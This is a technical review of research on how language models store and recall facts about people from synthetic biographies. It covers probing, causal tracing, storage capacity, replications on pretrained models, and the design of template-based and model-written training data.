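
The probe still predicts Forger's employer little better than chance when the text has reached "She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Two sentences later, at "She had a professional role at", it is almost always right. Allen-Zhu and Li take this as a sign that the model infers the employer from the earlier facts, and they call this inference a "flawed logic".

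Another model is trained on five entries about Forger, each with different wording and sentence order. One begins "Anya Briar Forger originated from Princeton, NJ" and gives her major next. Another might begin with her employer, leaving only her name to predict it from. A rule that predicts Meta Platforms from her birth date and university would fail whenever those facts came after the employer, but her name comes before the employer in all five entries. At the first position, before the text has given any attribute, the probes correctly predict 99.9% of employers, 99.8% of work cities and 100% of the other four attributes.

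The jump from 2.4% to 99.5% in the table is hard to interpret. Birth date and birth city together identify almost everyone, so a model that relied on them could have worked out the employer three sentences earlier. The last position adds the major and the phrase "had a professional role at", and the model may not look up an employer until the text calls for one. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed something similar with birth dates, which could become easier to read after words such as "was born on". P-probing shows when the employer becomes readable in the last layer, but not whether the model found it from the earlier facts or from the name together with the phrase.

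A more direct test is to remove the earlier facts. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, did this with pretrained models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters, which they trained further on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Some models trained on the biographies first and then on questions (two-stage training), while others trained on both together (mixed training). The researchers then tried to read a person's job from the full text before it, and from a shortened text with only the name and a phrase, such as "Meghan Charles was involved in work as". In the Llama model, accuracy on the shortened text was 81.6% of accuracy on the full text after mixed training, but only 47.8% after two-stage training. The two-stage model therefore relied more on the earlier facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation predicts, but only partly, since the name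 and phrase alone still gave almost half of the full accuracy.

### The puzzle of the single shuffle

The single+permute1 result seems to contradict this explanation. Compared with bioS single, giving each person one entry with its sentences in random order made attributes readable earlier but lowered question accuracy from 9.7% to 4.4%. At the first position, the probe's accuracy on birth cities rose from 5.9% to 19.2%.

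A short calculation removes most of the contradiction. When the order is random, the birth city comes next for one person in six at the first position. It comes next for one in five of those whose city is still to come at the second position, and so on. The model has memorized every entry, so the probe should be right whenever the city comes next. Suppose it guesses in all other cases and is right 2.5% of the time. With k attributes still to come, its accuracy would be

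1/k + (1 − 1/k) × 2.5%.

| Attributes still to come | Expected accuracy on birth city | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| 5 | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| 3 | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The formula fits closely, so a single shuffle did almost nothing to link the birth city to the name. Birth month follows the same pattern. Employer accuracy is higher than the formula predicts at later positions (57.9% with three attributes to come, against an expected 34.3%), probably because the text has often already given the work city, which narrows down the employer.

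The same effect can inflate the probe's accuracy for any shuffled version. For single+permute5, the reported accuracy for birth city at the first position is 58.0%, but it falls to about 50% after excluding the people whose city comes next. Excluding them makes no difference for multi5+permute, where the probe is right for nearly everyone.

### Attributes in pairs

Allen-Zhu and Li built another dataset, bioS couple, to test whether the model attaches one attribute to another. They paired the six sentences in a fixed order: birth date before birth city, university before major, and employer before work city. They then shuffled the three pairs, which gives six possible orders, and grouped the P-probing results by which attributes had already appeared in the text.

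The probe was much better at predicting the second attribute of a pair once the first had appeared. This held even when each person had two differently worded entries. With five entries, the effect was weaker but still present.

I would not put much weight on this comparison, though the design looks clean at first.

The pairs stay together, so if the birth date has appeared and the birth city has not, the birth city always comes next. The probe then reads the hidden state right after a phrase like "spent her early years in", where a model that has memorized the entry will predict the city correctly whichever clue it uses. The lower accuracy before the pair begins is more informative because it shows that the model had not fully attached the second attribute to the name.

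Work city does depend on employer, because each company has only one city. In bioS single, the probe's accuracy on work city rises from 13.0% to 69.1% at the position just before the employer, when the text has given neither. The model is about to produce the employer there, and a linear classifier can map each employer to its city. The probe has probably found the employer, not a separate record of the city, which fits the model's poor answers to questions about work cities.

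### Reading attributes from the name alone

P-probing depends on the wording of the biography, so Allen-Zhu and Li also used Q-probing, which does not. Its input is the person's full name between a start marker and an end marker. A linear classifier predicts each attribute from the last hidden state at the end marker. Because bare names look quite unlike the training text, the researchers allowed a larger correction to the embedding layer than in P-probing, of rank 16 for bioS and rank 32 for bioR. Raising these ranks to 64 and 128 was unnecessary. As before, they froze the rest of the model and tested the probe on people it had not trained on.

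Q-probing accuracy closely followed question accuracy across versions of the biographies. Both were low for single entries and rose with augmentation. Allen-Zhu and Li take this to mean that a model can extract a fact if and only if it stores the fact almost entirely on the person's name.

But Q-probing and question fine-tuning with LoRA are very similar tests. In both, researchers train a small number of parameters on half of the people to get from a name to an attribute, then test the result on the other half. Q-probing changes the embedding layer and adds a classifier, while the LoRA fine-tuning changes the embedding layer and some of the attention matrices. So it would be surprising if their results differed much. Their agreement shows that the failure is not due to the wording of the questions or to difficulty in writing out an answer, but it is weaker evidence about how the model stores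 the facts.

P-probing is less like the question test, so it is a more independent check. The table compares the probe's accuracy near the start of the entry with question accuracy on held-out people. The probe only has to predict the first token, so its task is slightly easier.

| Version of bioS | Employer, probe | Employer, questions | Work city, probe | Work city, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
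| single | 1.2% | 1.1% | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| single+fullname | 53.1% | 50.5% | 31.3% | 14.1% |
| multi5+fullname | 98.1% | 91.9% | 58.8% | 26.8% |
| multi5+permute | 99.9% | 95.1% | 99.8% | 98.7% |

For employers, the share the probe recovers closely matches the share the model can give in answer to a question. For work cities, the probe recovers about twice as many as the model can give in the two middle rows. The probe may be partly inferring the city from the employer, which would explain the gap, but the gap also means that an attribute can be readable early without being extractable.

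Birth dates in bioS single are a clearer exception. The model must predict the date from the name and a phrase, and the probe recovers the month for 100% of people, yet the model correctly answers only a third of birth-date questions. It may have linked the date to the name in combination with one exact wording, which the question does not repeat. A link to the name therefore seems necessary for answering directly, but it is not enough if it works only in the original sentence.

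### A model with attention in both directions

Sentence order matters in a GPT-style model because each position can draw only on earlier ones. BERT doesn't have this restriction, so Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether removing it solves the problem. They gave their GPT-2 model attention in both directions and trained it to restore hidden words. They selected 15% of the words at random, masked most of these, and trained for 150,000 steps, almost twice as long as the ordinary model. At test time, they put as many masks after each question as the answer had tokens, which gave the model the answer's length.

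The model did well on birth dates and majors and badly on the other attributes, even with augmented biographies. Mixed training was only slightly better. The Q-probing results again matched the question results.

According to the researchers, a hidden word is easiest to predict from related words nearby. When "Bellevue" is hidden in "Bellevue, WA", the state is still visible about 85% of the time, and it rules out most of the 200 cities. The model therefore learns to connect the city with the state, and training does less to connect either with the person. The same happens with the words in a company or university name. This shortcut doesn't work for birth dates, because the month, day and year give no information about each other, or for the many majors that are a single word.

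Fixed sentence order is therefore only one way for a model to avoid using the name. Petroni and colleagues would probably have missed this weakness in BERT, because their test allowed only single-token answers.

### How pretrained models recall facts

Other researchers have studied recall in models trained on ordinary text. Zucchet and colleagues summarize the usual account in three steps:

1. Early attention gathers the tokens of a name at its last token, so that the hidden state at "Forger" represents the full name.
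2. Feed-forward layers use this as a key to look up what the model has stored about the person, and add it to the hidden state.
3. Later attention selects the attribute that the text calls for and moves it to the position where the model predicts the next token.

This account would explain why the single biographies fail. If the model learned to look up the employer using a key made from the birth date, university and major, a question that gives only the name will not produce the right key.

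Some of the best evidence for the account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked attention from the last position to the subject's name over several consecutive layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words had its effect in earlier layers, where it cut the probability by 35% to 45%. So information from the rest of the prompt reaches the last position first, followed by information about the subject.

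To see what the name's hidden state contained, Geva and colleagues converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the average of the name's initial token vectors, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. The measure is rough, since the top tokens for Sukarno, an Indonesian president, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok". But the result fits the P-probing results for multi5+permute, where the model had already encoded many facts about a person before it needed any of them to predict the text.

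In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name so that the model gets the fact wrong, then restores one hidden state at a time to see which ones recover the correct answer. They traced recall to feed-forward layers at the last token of the name. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the procedure on 17 models. The earlier finding held for GPT and most Llama models, but in Qwen models early attention had a larger effect than the feed-forward layers.

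Choe and colleagues' results give mixed support to their conclusion that Qwen models store many of their facts in attention. When they disrupted the most important attention layer in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the restored effect fell by only 8%, compared with 84% for the most important feed-forward layer. Switching off several early attention layers did more damage, but this would also stop the first parts of a name from reaching its last token. The model could then fail to look up a fact even if it had stored it in a feed-forward layer.

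The third step also combines several mechanisms rather than relying on a single lookup. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some attention heads extract facts about the subject whether or not they are relevant to the prompt, others promote plausible answers to the type of question, and a third group does both. The correct answer scores highest because these contributions add up. *InversionView* (2024) likewise found that heads usually move a subject's main attribute, whichever attribute the prompt is about. The adding of separate contributions may help explain why fine-tuned models sometimes give generic answers. If the name contributes little, the heads that respond to the question would still favor a common answer such as "New York, NY".

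More recent work broadly agrees with this account. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the attention-blocking test in English and other languages and found that information about both the subject and the question reaches the last position in layers 10 to 20. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that if a subject's hidden state holds the answers to several questions, either a feed-forward layer or attention alone can pick out the right one. Both mechanisms work in principle, so different models could well use different ones.

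Geva and colleagues and Choe and colleagues both used only facts that their models predicted correctly, so their results give little evidence about why recall fails. Zhang and colleagues compared successful and failed recall. They trained a classifier to read a person's job from the hidden state that a question produces, and tested it on held-out people. After two-stage training, the classifier could often read the job from the hidden state in the biography but not from the one produced by the question, which means the model had stored the fact but the question did not retrieve it.

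They also measured how similar the two hidden states were. After mixed training, the similarity passed the threshold separating right answers from wrong ones for 76% of held-out people, compared with 20% after two-stage training. This second result is less convincing, because the researchers chose which features to compare partly by how well those features distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

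Zhang and colleagues also qualify the idea that models store facts on the name alone. Their probes did much better with a name and a phrase such as "was involved in work as" than with only the name. A model may therefore be able to answer a question about someone's job even if the job is not available in its last layer right after it processes the name. Their probes had no correction to the embedding layer, which could explain some of the difference from Q-probing.

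All of these probes are limited because a classifier may find information in a hidden state that the model never uses. Changing the hidden state and seeing how the answer changes is a better test, but it still does not establish where a fact is stored. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes experiments in which researchers changed a fact by editing weights in a different place from the one causal tracing identified.

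Interventions may also work better on invented people than on real facts. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four pretrained models further on biographies that gave some people two different universities or employers. They then tried to switch the models' answers by copying in the output of one attention layer from a twin model trained without the contradictions. With the best layer for each dataset, this worked for 61.9% of invented cases in a Llama model, but only 42.5% of real-world ones. In OPT, an older model from Meta, the figures were 66.5% and 30.3%. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which checked only the first token of the invented names but the whole answer for real facts. Attention heads specializing in one of the two competing facts were also far more common in the invented cases, so the circuits that researchers find in biography-trained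 models may be cleaner than those in models trained on ordinary text.

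## Replications at larger scale and with pretrained models

Allen-Zhu and Li's 2023 results came from small models trained from scratch, in most runs only on biographies. The same researchers have since repeated the successful part of the experiment with far more people, and an independent group has reproduced it at the original size. Other groups have looked for the failure on single biographies in pretrained models and found that it is usually milder but still present.

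### Up to 20 million people

In their 2024 follow-up, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many bits of fact a model can store per parameter. They used only the model's loss on names and attribute values, because a phrase like "received mentorship and guidance" contains no information about the person. For N people and a model with P parameters, with both losses in bits and totalled over one person's entry, the measure is

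bits per parameter = N × [(27.3 − name loss) + (47.6 − attribute loss)] / P.

The 27.3 is log₂ of the 160 million possible names, and 47.6 is the information in one person's attributes. A model that has learned how the values are distributed but nothing about individuals has an attribute loss of 47.6, so it scores zero on that part, while one that predicts every value with certainty scores the full 47.6.

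The name loss cannot reach zero because the model cannot predict whose entry comes next. With 20 million people, the lowest possible name loss is log₂(20,000,000) ≈ 24.3 bits, which leaves 3 bits per name. The data for the whole population therefore contain about 20 million × 50.6 ≈ 1 billion bits.

The best results on this measure are about two bits per parameter at 1,000 exposures and about one bit per parameter at 100. These capacities held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, none of which stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter.

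A model can score high on storage and still be unable to answer questions about most of the facts it has stored. When each person had one unchanging entry, models still stored about two bits per parameter, only slightly less than with varied entries. In the closest 2023 version, single+permute1, accuracy on held-out people was 4.4%.

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the question test with LoRA for the varied biographies, leaving out the work city. Accuracy on the questions was close to accuracy on the biographies. Only models at their capacity limit did noticeably worse, by a factor of about 1.2.

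They also trained models with the Llama and Mistral architectures, again from random parameters. These models stored as much as GPT-2 at 1,000 exposures but about 1.3 times less at 100. The researchers traced this gap to a type of feed-forward layer that is harder to train. GPT-2 with no feed-forward layers still stored about two bits per parameter at 1,000 exposures, so attention can store facts too, as Choe and colleagues suspected it does in Qwen. These comparisons measured only storage, and the researchers ran the question test only on GPT-2.

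Storage also depends on the rest of the training text. In one experiment, seven eighths of the text described 100 million other people, so many that the model rarely trained on any of them twice. Capacity for the remaining facts, each seen 100 times, fell by a factor of 20. Starting each entry that contained those facts with a special marker, much as a web page might start with its domain name, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Capacity did not fall when the extra text repeatedly described only 1,000 people.

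### An independent run from scratch

Karmim, Martí and colleagues rebuilt the 2023 experiment with 100,000 new people in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026). Besides the original six attributes, each person had a friend and an enemy from the same population. They gave each person five entries with different wordings and sentence orders, as in multi5+permute, and trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on these entries.

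After LoRA fine-tuning on questions about other people, the GPT-2 model answered 97% of single-fact questions about held-out people correctly. A Llama-style model of the same size scored 95%. Both are close to the original 96.6%, so other researchers have reproduced the success with varied biographies, including with another architecture. However, the new models trained for much longer. The GPT-2 run used ten times as many tokens as the original, giving more than 3,000 exposures per fact instead of 540.

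A breakdown by attribute gives 92% for birth dates, 96% for employers and 86% for friends. Friends are harder to name than employers because there are 100,000 possible people but only 263 companies. None of these attributes reaches 97%, so the breakdown may come from a different fine-tuning run.

Karmim and colleagues also fine-tuned all the parameters on a mixture of single-fact and two-step questions. Accuracy on single-fact questions about held-out people fell to 1%, compared with 93% for LoRA on the same mixture. Fine-tuning all the parameters on questions can therefore make even well-augmented facts inaccessible.

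Models almost always failed the two-step questions, such as when someone's friend was born, unless pretraining had included statements that combined both steps for that person.

Because everyone in this study had five entries, it did not test the failure on single biographies.

### Single biographies in pretrained models

Zhang and colleagues came closest to repeating that failure, in a short paper for the 2026 meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing, which does not peer-review its papers. Their dataset had one six-sentence entry for each of 10,000 people, always with the facts in the same order. The table gives accuracy on held-out people for two pretrained models, Llama-3.2-3B and the older Pythia, after two-stage and mixed training.

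| Attribute, in text order | Llama, two-stage | Llama, mixed | Pythia, two-stage | Pythia, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 57.3% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% | 61.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% | 7.5% | 58.3% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% | 6.6% | 57.0% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% | 3.1% | 35.2% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% | 19.7% | 24.2% |
| **Average** | **35.9%** | **74.7%** | **10.5%** | **48.9%** |

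With two-stage training, Llama's average is more than three times the 2023 model's 9.7%, but less than half of what mixed training achieved. Pythia's average is about the same as the 2023 figure, so pretraining on ordinary text is not enough to remove the failure. Llama-3.2 was pretrained on far more text than Pythia, which could explain the difference, but the two models also differ in other ways.

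Guessing inflates the blood type scores, because there are only eight common types and a guess would be right about one time in eight. For the other five attributes, Llama's accuracy falls steadily from the start of the entry to the end.

This experiment also tests forgetting directly, which the 2023 paper did not. After fine-tuning the models on questions, Zhang and colleagues gave them the biographies again. Llama still predicted 97.2% of the attributes correctly, down from 98.7%. It had forgotten almost nothing, yet it answered nearly two thirds of the questions about held-out people incorrectly. Pythia forgot more, falling from 99.8% to 88.7%, but far too little to explain its 10.5% accuracy on those questions.

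### New Wikipedia articles

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran a similar study on real documents in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*. They trained Llama-2 on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 2023 films until it could predict the articles almost perfectly. Most of the articles were too recent to be in its pretraining text. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about 1,720 of the articles and tested it on questions about 256 others.

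| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Articles, then questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Articles and questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Questions and their articles first, then the test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| None, but with the article to read | 72.2% | 78.2% |

The larger model could answer almost half of the questions after standard two-stage training. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with the 2023 failure and suggest that Llama-2 had already learned to retrieve facts in answer to questions because its pretraining text contained both documents and questions. This is plausible and fits the small effect of the question stage, which added only three to five percentage points to the score after training on the articles alone. But the model could already answer some of the questions before it had trained on the articles.

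Forgetting does not explain the remaining gap here either. The smaller model scored 30.2% when the researchers kept the test articles in the training data during the question stage, and 30.3% when they left them out.

Training on questions before the new articles worked best. Jiang and colleagues argue that a model that has already practised answering questions will store new facts in a form it can retrieve when asked about them. As evidence, when they repeated each practice question and its article together, accuracy was 38.2% with the question first and 27.2% with the article first. The gap was much smaller, 45.9% against 43.2%, when they spread the repetitions across training.

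The benefit also held for invented people. After training on bioS biographies, Llama-2 7B answered 29.6% of questions about them correctly, and 58.1% if it had first been trained on questions and articles about other Wikipedia topics. These figures are hard to compare with the original 9.7% because the paper does not state how many people there were or how many entries each had.

### Facts late in a document

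Zhang and colleagues put each attribute in the same position in every biography, so employers might have been harder to recall for some reason other than coming late. Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of position in *Where is the answer?*. They wrote biographies of 3,000 invented people with nine attributes each, using the same template for everyone, and trained Llama-2 Chat on the biographies mixed with questions about 2,000 of the people. They repeated this with only the birth date sentence moved to different positions.

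Accuracy on birth dates was high when the sentence stating them came first and dropped substantially when it came in the middle or at the end. Only the position had changed, so position affected accuracy. This happened even with mixed training, which had avoided most of the failure in 2023.

Film articles from Wikipedia showed a similar pattern:

| Sentence containing the answer | 7B | 13B | 70B |
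|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40.9% | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| Second | 6.3% | 8.7% | 27.2% |
| Third | 8.1% | 18.8% | 24.4% |
| Sixth or later | 10.7% | 14.7% | 22.8% |

Differences in the questions probably explain part of this drop, since an article's first sentence tends to contain simple facts such as who directed the film. But accuracy also fell when the researchers moved that sentence later in the article.

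Another test suggests why. Saito and colleagues measured the model's loss on the moved sentence without the text that had preceded it in training. The later the sentence had appeared in the article, the higher the loss, even though the model could predict the complete article almost perfectly. The model had learned to rely on the earlier sentences, much as Allen-Zhu and Li had inferred from their probes.

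If so, making the earlier text less reliable should help. The researchers replaced random input tokens during training but still trained the model to predict the original text. On the film articles, this raised the 7B model's average from 14.9% to 30.4% and the 70B model's from 31.7% to 46.2%. Adding four ChatGPT rewrites of each article raised the 7B average to 21.9%, but the score for answers from the sixth sentence onward rose only from 10.7% to 13.2%. The rewrites mostly kept the original sentence order, so this result agrees with the 2023 finding that rewording text helps less than reordering it.

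Shuffling the sentences helped on Wikipedia but gave the lowest accuracy of any method on the biographies. This conflicts with the 2023 result, in which five shuffles raised accuracy from 9.7% to 70%. Saito and colleagues suspect that their model had not finished learning the shuffled biographies.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Elusive Clues in Knowledge Learning by Contrasting Attention of Language Models*, found the same weakness in newer models. They trained Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 on five-sentence biographies in a fixed format. They don't report any fine-tuning on questions.

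| Model | Birth date | Birth city | University | Major | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 99% | 12% | 54% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 100% | 51% | 89% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 91% | 20% | 34% | 9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 95% | 36% | 73% | 66% |

All four models did well on the first two facts and much worse on the rest, and the trend held when the researchers changed the order of the facts. But every model did better on majors than on universities, which come earlier. Exact-match scoring may be partly responsible. When the researchers gave partial credit for matching words, Llama 3 8B's score on universities rose from 20% to 55%.

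Just before the employer's name, the models attended mostly to words such as "professional role" and to the earlier facts, and very little to the person's name. Larger models attended to the name somewhat more. These are averages over all layers and heads, so a few heads could still be looking up the name. But adding copies of the training text with some words deleted raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on employers from 66% to 96%. The deletions tended to spare words that the larger model attended to more than the smaller one did.

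### Comparing the studies

The accuracies below are for people whose questions the model had not trained on.

| Study | Starting model | People | Wordings per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original authors** | | | | |
| 2023 experiments | Random parameters | 100,000 | 1 | 9.7% |
| 2023 experiments | Random parameters | 100,000 | 5, in varied orders | 96.6% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024 | Random parameters | Up to 20 million | New each time | Close to the share memorized |
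| **Other groups** | | | | |
| Karmim and colleagues | Random parameters | 100,000 | 5, in varied orders | 95% to 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 10,000 | 1 | 35.9%; mixed 74.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pythia | 10,000 | 1 | 10.5%; mixed 48.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Not given | Not given | 29.6%; 58.1% with earlier question practice |
| Saito and colleagues | Llama-2 Chat | 3,000 | 1 | Lower for later facts |
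| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3, Gemma 2 | Not given | 1 | 47% to 80%, averaged over attributes |

None of the other groups in the table trained a model from scratch on one biography per person, so the evidence for the most extreme version of the failure still comes from the original authors' own runs. Jiang's group was also not entirely independent of the original authors, since several of Jiang's co-authors worked at Meta, as Allen-Zhu did, and the group thanked him for help with the experiments.

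The experiments with pretrained models also differ from the 2023 experiments in their data and training. For example, Zhang and colleagues used biographies of a tenth as many people, and trained their Llama model for only about 22 passes over them, compared with 540 in 2023. We therefore can't tell from the higher scores how much of the improvement comes from pretraining. A cleaner test would compare a pretrained model with one trained from random parameters, using the same questions and the same data, with one biography per person.

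## Biographies from templates and biographies written by language models

Most results so far come from biographies that researchers assembled from sentence templates. Language models can write more natural biographies, but researchers can't fully control the content. The choice of method affects what an experiment can measure.

### What templates make easy

With templates, experimenters know every fact in the training text, how often the model trains on it, and what score a model would get by guessing. They can also change one thing at a time. In bioS, for example, one version varies only the sentence order and another only the wording.

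The disadvantage is that the text is very uniform. The 100,000 people have only 263 employers and 200 birth cities among them, and each sentence states exactly one fact. Apart from the work city, the facts about a person are also unrelated, whereas a real accountant has often studied accounting.

In their 2024 follow-up, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether their capacity results depended on these short lists of values. They replaced the cities and employers with random strings, in sentences that began "Anya Briar Forger's ID 7 is", which are even less like ordinary writing. They varied the number of IDs per person and the number of pieces in each ID from 1 to 50, and the number of possible strings for each piece from 10 to 10,000. The best models still stored about two bits per parameter, so that figure does not depend on the particular lists in bioS.

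### What Llama added

Llama added details to Hunter Bennett Kenny's biography in bioR, as it did when it gave Nicole Kevin Pratt a husband and children. His prompt contained only the usual six facts, but Llama added that he was president of the student council, interned for Senator Chuck Schumer, graduated cum laude, and lives in Brooklyn.

Some of these additions make the facts being tested easier to guess. Johnathan Charles Wade's prompt named his employer, the insurance company Allstate, but not his job. Llama's entry calls him "a successful insurance agent who works for Allstate". The words "insurance agent" narrow down the employer before the text names it, so a model could predict "Allstate" fairly well without knowing anything about Wade. Forger's entry likewise introduces her as a social media strategist just before it names Meta Platforms. A low loss on employers in bioR is therefore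 weaker evidence of knowledge than a low loss in bioS. Questions avoid this problem because they give only the person's name.

The number of exposures to each fact is also less clear. Pratt's entry mentions her employer four times, counting the abbreviation "P&G", but her birth date only once. One pass through the data therefore exposes the model to some facts more often than others, and the imbalance differs between people.

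### Comparing bioS with bioR

Llama varied the order of the facts, so bioR single is already partly shuffled and is closer to bioS single+permute1 than to bioS single. Allen-Zhu and Li paired it with bioS single+permute1 when they tested whether adding well-documented people to the training data helps a model answer questions about everyone else.

| Training, with one entry for each person tested | bioS | bioR |
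|---|---|---|
| Biographies, then questions | 9.7% (fixed order), 4.4% (one shuffle) | 10.0% |
| Biographies and questions mixed | 86.6% (fixed order) | 77.7% |
| Biographies plus five varied entries each for 100,000 other people, then questions | 86.8% (one shuffle) | 76.3% |

The failure on single biographies and both ways of avoiding it appear in both datasets, so they do not depend on the bioS templates. When training works, accuracy is about 10 points lower on bioR than on bioS. The bioR model was more than twice as large and trained for nearly twice as many steps, so the lower accuracy is probably due to the bioR text.

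Strict marking of forms such as "MIT" could explain some of the gap. But accuracy rose from 76.3% to 82.2% when the researchers replaced pronouns and partial names in bioR with full names. This replacement did not change how Llama had written the values, so at least part of the gap has another cause.

BioR is also less useful for explaining why training on several biographies of a person works better than training on one. Five Llama biographies of the same person differ in wording, order and invented details, so any of these differences could cause the improvement.

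### Whether invented details use up storage

A model that memorizes incidental details from a biography has less room for other facts. In their capacity study, Allen-Zhu and Li tested how much this matters by having Llama 2 write 40 biographies for each of up to a million people. The text for a million people took up 22 gigabytes, but the names and attributes in it contain only about 55 million bits, or 7 megabytes, of information.

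Models trained on this text stored about two bits per parameter at 1,000 exposures, only slightly less than models trained on templates. The researchers attribute the small loss to irrelevant content that Llama 2 generated. Storing facts that have been rewritten many times therefore does not require a much larger model.

This result may not apply to bioR single. In the capacity study, each person had 40 biographies, so 1,000 exposures meant only 25 passes over each one. A detail that appeared in only one biography was therefore repeated far less often than the person's real attributes. In bioR single, each person has one biography, which the model trained on about 1,000 times. An invented internship is repeated as often as the birth date, and nothing in the training data distinguishes it from the attributes the experiments test.

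### Templates rebuilt to measure knowledge without questions

Testing a model's knowledge with questions is slow because researchers have to fine-tune the model on questions each time they want a score. Zucchet and colleagues redesigned the templates so that they could track knowledge throughout training from the model's loss on biographies.

The original templates were unsuitable for this. In the bioS sentence "She calls Palmdale, CA her birthplace," the model has to predict "Palmdale" before any words show that the sentence is about a birthplace. If the sentences come in random order, even a model that has stored every fact about the person cannot reliably predict what follows "She calls". Part of its loss would then come from uncertainty about which attribute the sentence gives.

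The researchers used a language model to help write 25 new templates for each attribute. They checked by hand that the full name and the type of attribute always come before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." A model with perfect knowledge can therefore reach a loss of zero on the values. They also chose each person's current location independently of the employer, so none of the six attributes can be inferred from another.

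They also made a smaller change to tokenization. A tokenizer may turn "1990." into a single token, so they inserted names and values after tokenizing the rest of the text. This ensures that the year and the full stop are always separate tokens.

The researchers used 20 of the 25 templates for training and held back the other 5 for testing, with a different split for each person. A person's held-back wordings appear in other people's training biographies, but never with that person's name. If the model predicts the right university, it cannot be repeating a memorized sentence. Training also draws new templates and a new sentence order every time a person comes up. With 20⁶ × 6! ≈ 46 billion possible biographies per person, the model almost never trains on the same one twice.

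The score to beat is the no-knowledge baseline, the loss of a model that knows the lists of possible values but nothing about individuals. Birthplaces and current locations come from 800 cities, universities from a list of 200, majors from 100 and employers from 500. With 200 possible birth years, 12 months and 31 days, there are 74,400 birth dates. The average per attribute is

(2 log₂ 800 + log₂ 200 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 500 + log₂ 74,400) / 6 ≈ 9.8 bits.

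A model with a lower loss than this on held-back wordings must have learned something about particular people. This comparison requires summing the loss over all the tokens in a value. Averaging over tokens would make long university names look better known than they are, because the last few words are often easy to guess from the first.

When Zucchet and colleagues varied the templates, they found that shuffling the sentences was crucial and that some variety in wording was also necessary.

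Their measure is still a substitute for asking the model questions. A model can predict a fact in a biography and still fail to answer a question about it, as the birth dates in bioS single showed. Testing on held-back wordings makes this mismatch less likely, but those wordings are still statements of a kind the model has seen. The substitute is probably safe for text this varied, because accuracy on questions was close to accuracy on varied biographies in the 2024 capacity study.

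### Invented events in the style of the web

In *FictionalQA* (2025), Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues moved further from templates. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events, including one about ice cream carts run by AI. For each event, GPT-4o wrote a fictsheet, a structured list of people, places, dates and causes, and then turned it into 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts.

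GPT-4o also wrote five questions about each document, or 7,500 in all. The researchers removed exact duplicates and any questions that GPT-4o could answer without the document, which left 3,036.

They then continued training Llama and Gemma models of up to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. When they raised the share of invented documents to 50% or 100%, the models seemed to memorize them word for word without learning anything more general.

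The experiments measured how well models memorized sequences and facts. To test sequences, the researchers gave the model a document without its last 50 tokens and checked whether it reproduced them exactly. To test facts, they used multiple-choice questions with four options and did not train the model on any questions. Accuracy on the questions rose within the first 500 training steps, well before the strongest models could reproduce all the endings, so learning from a document does not require memorizing it word for word.

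Models trained on the fictsheets memorized them almost perfectly but improved least on the questions, although a fictsheet states the facts more plainly than a news article does. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that models learn facts better from varied text. However, the training set had only 66 fictsheets, compared with about 1,000 documents, so each fictsheet was repeated far more often during training. The experiment cannot separate the effects of format and repetition.

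A harder problem appeared when the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about two thirds of the events and asked questions about all of them:

| Questions about | Number of questions | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 1,984 | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events left out of training | 1,052 | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

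The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about. The half-point difference between the gains is well within the sampling error of about 1.7 points for this many questions. A model trained only on the web text did not improve, so the gain came from the invented documents, but little of it can have come from their specific facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models mostly learned general patterns in this kind of text.

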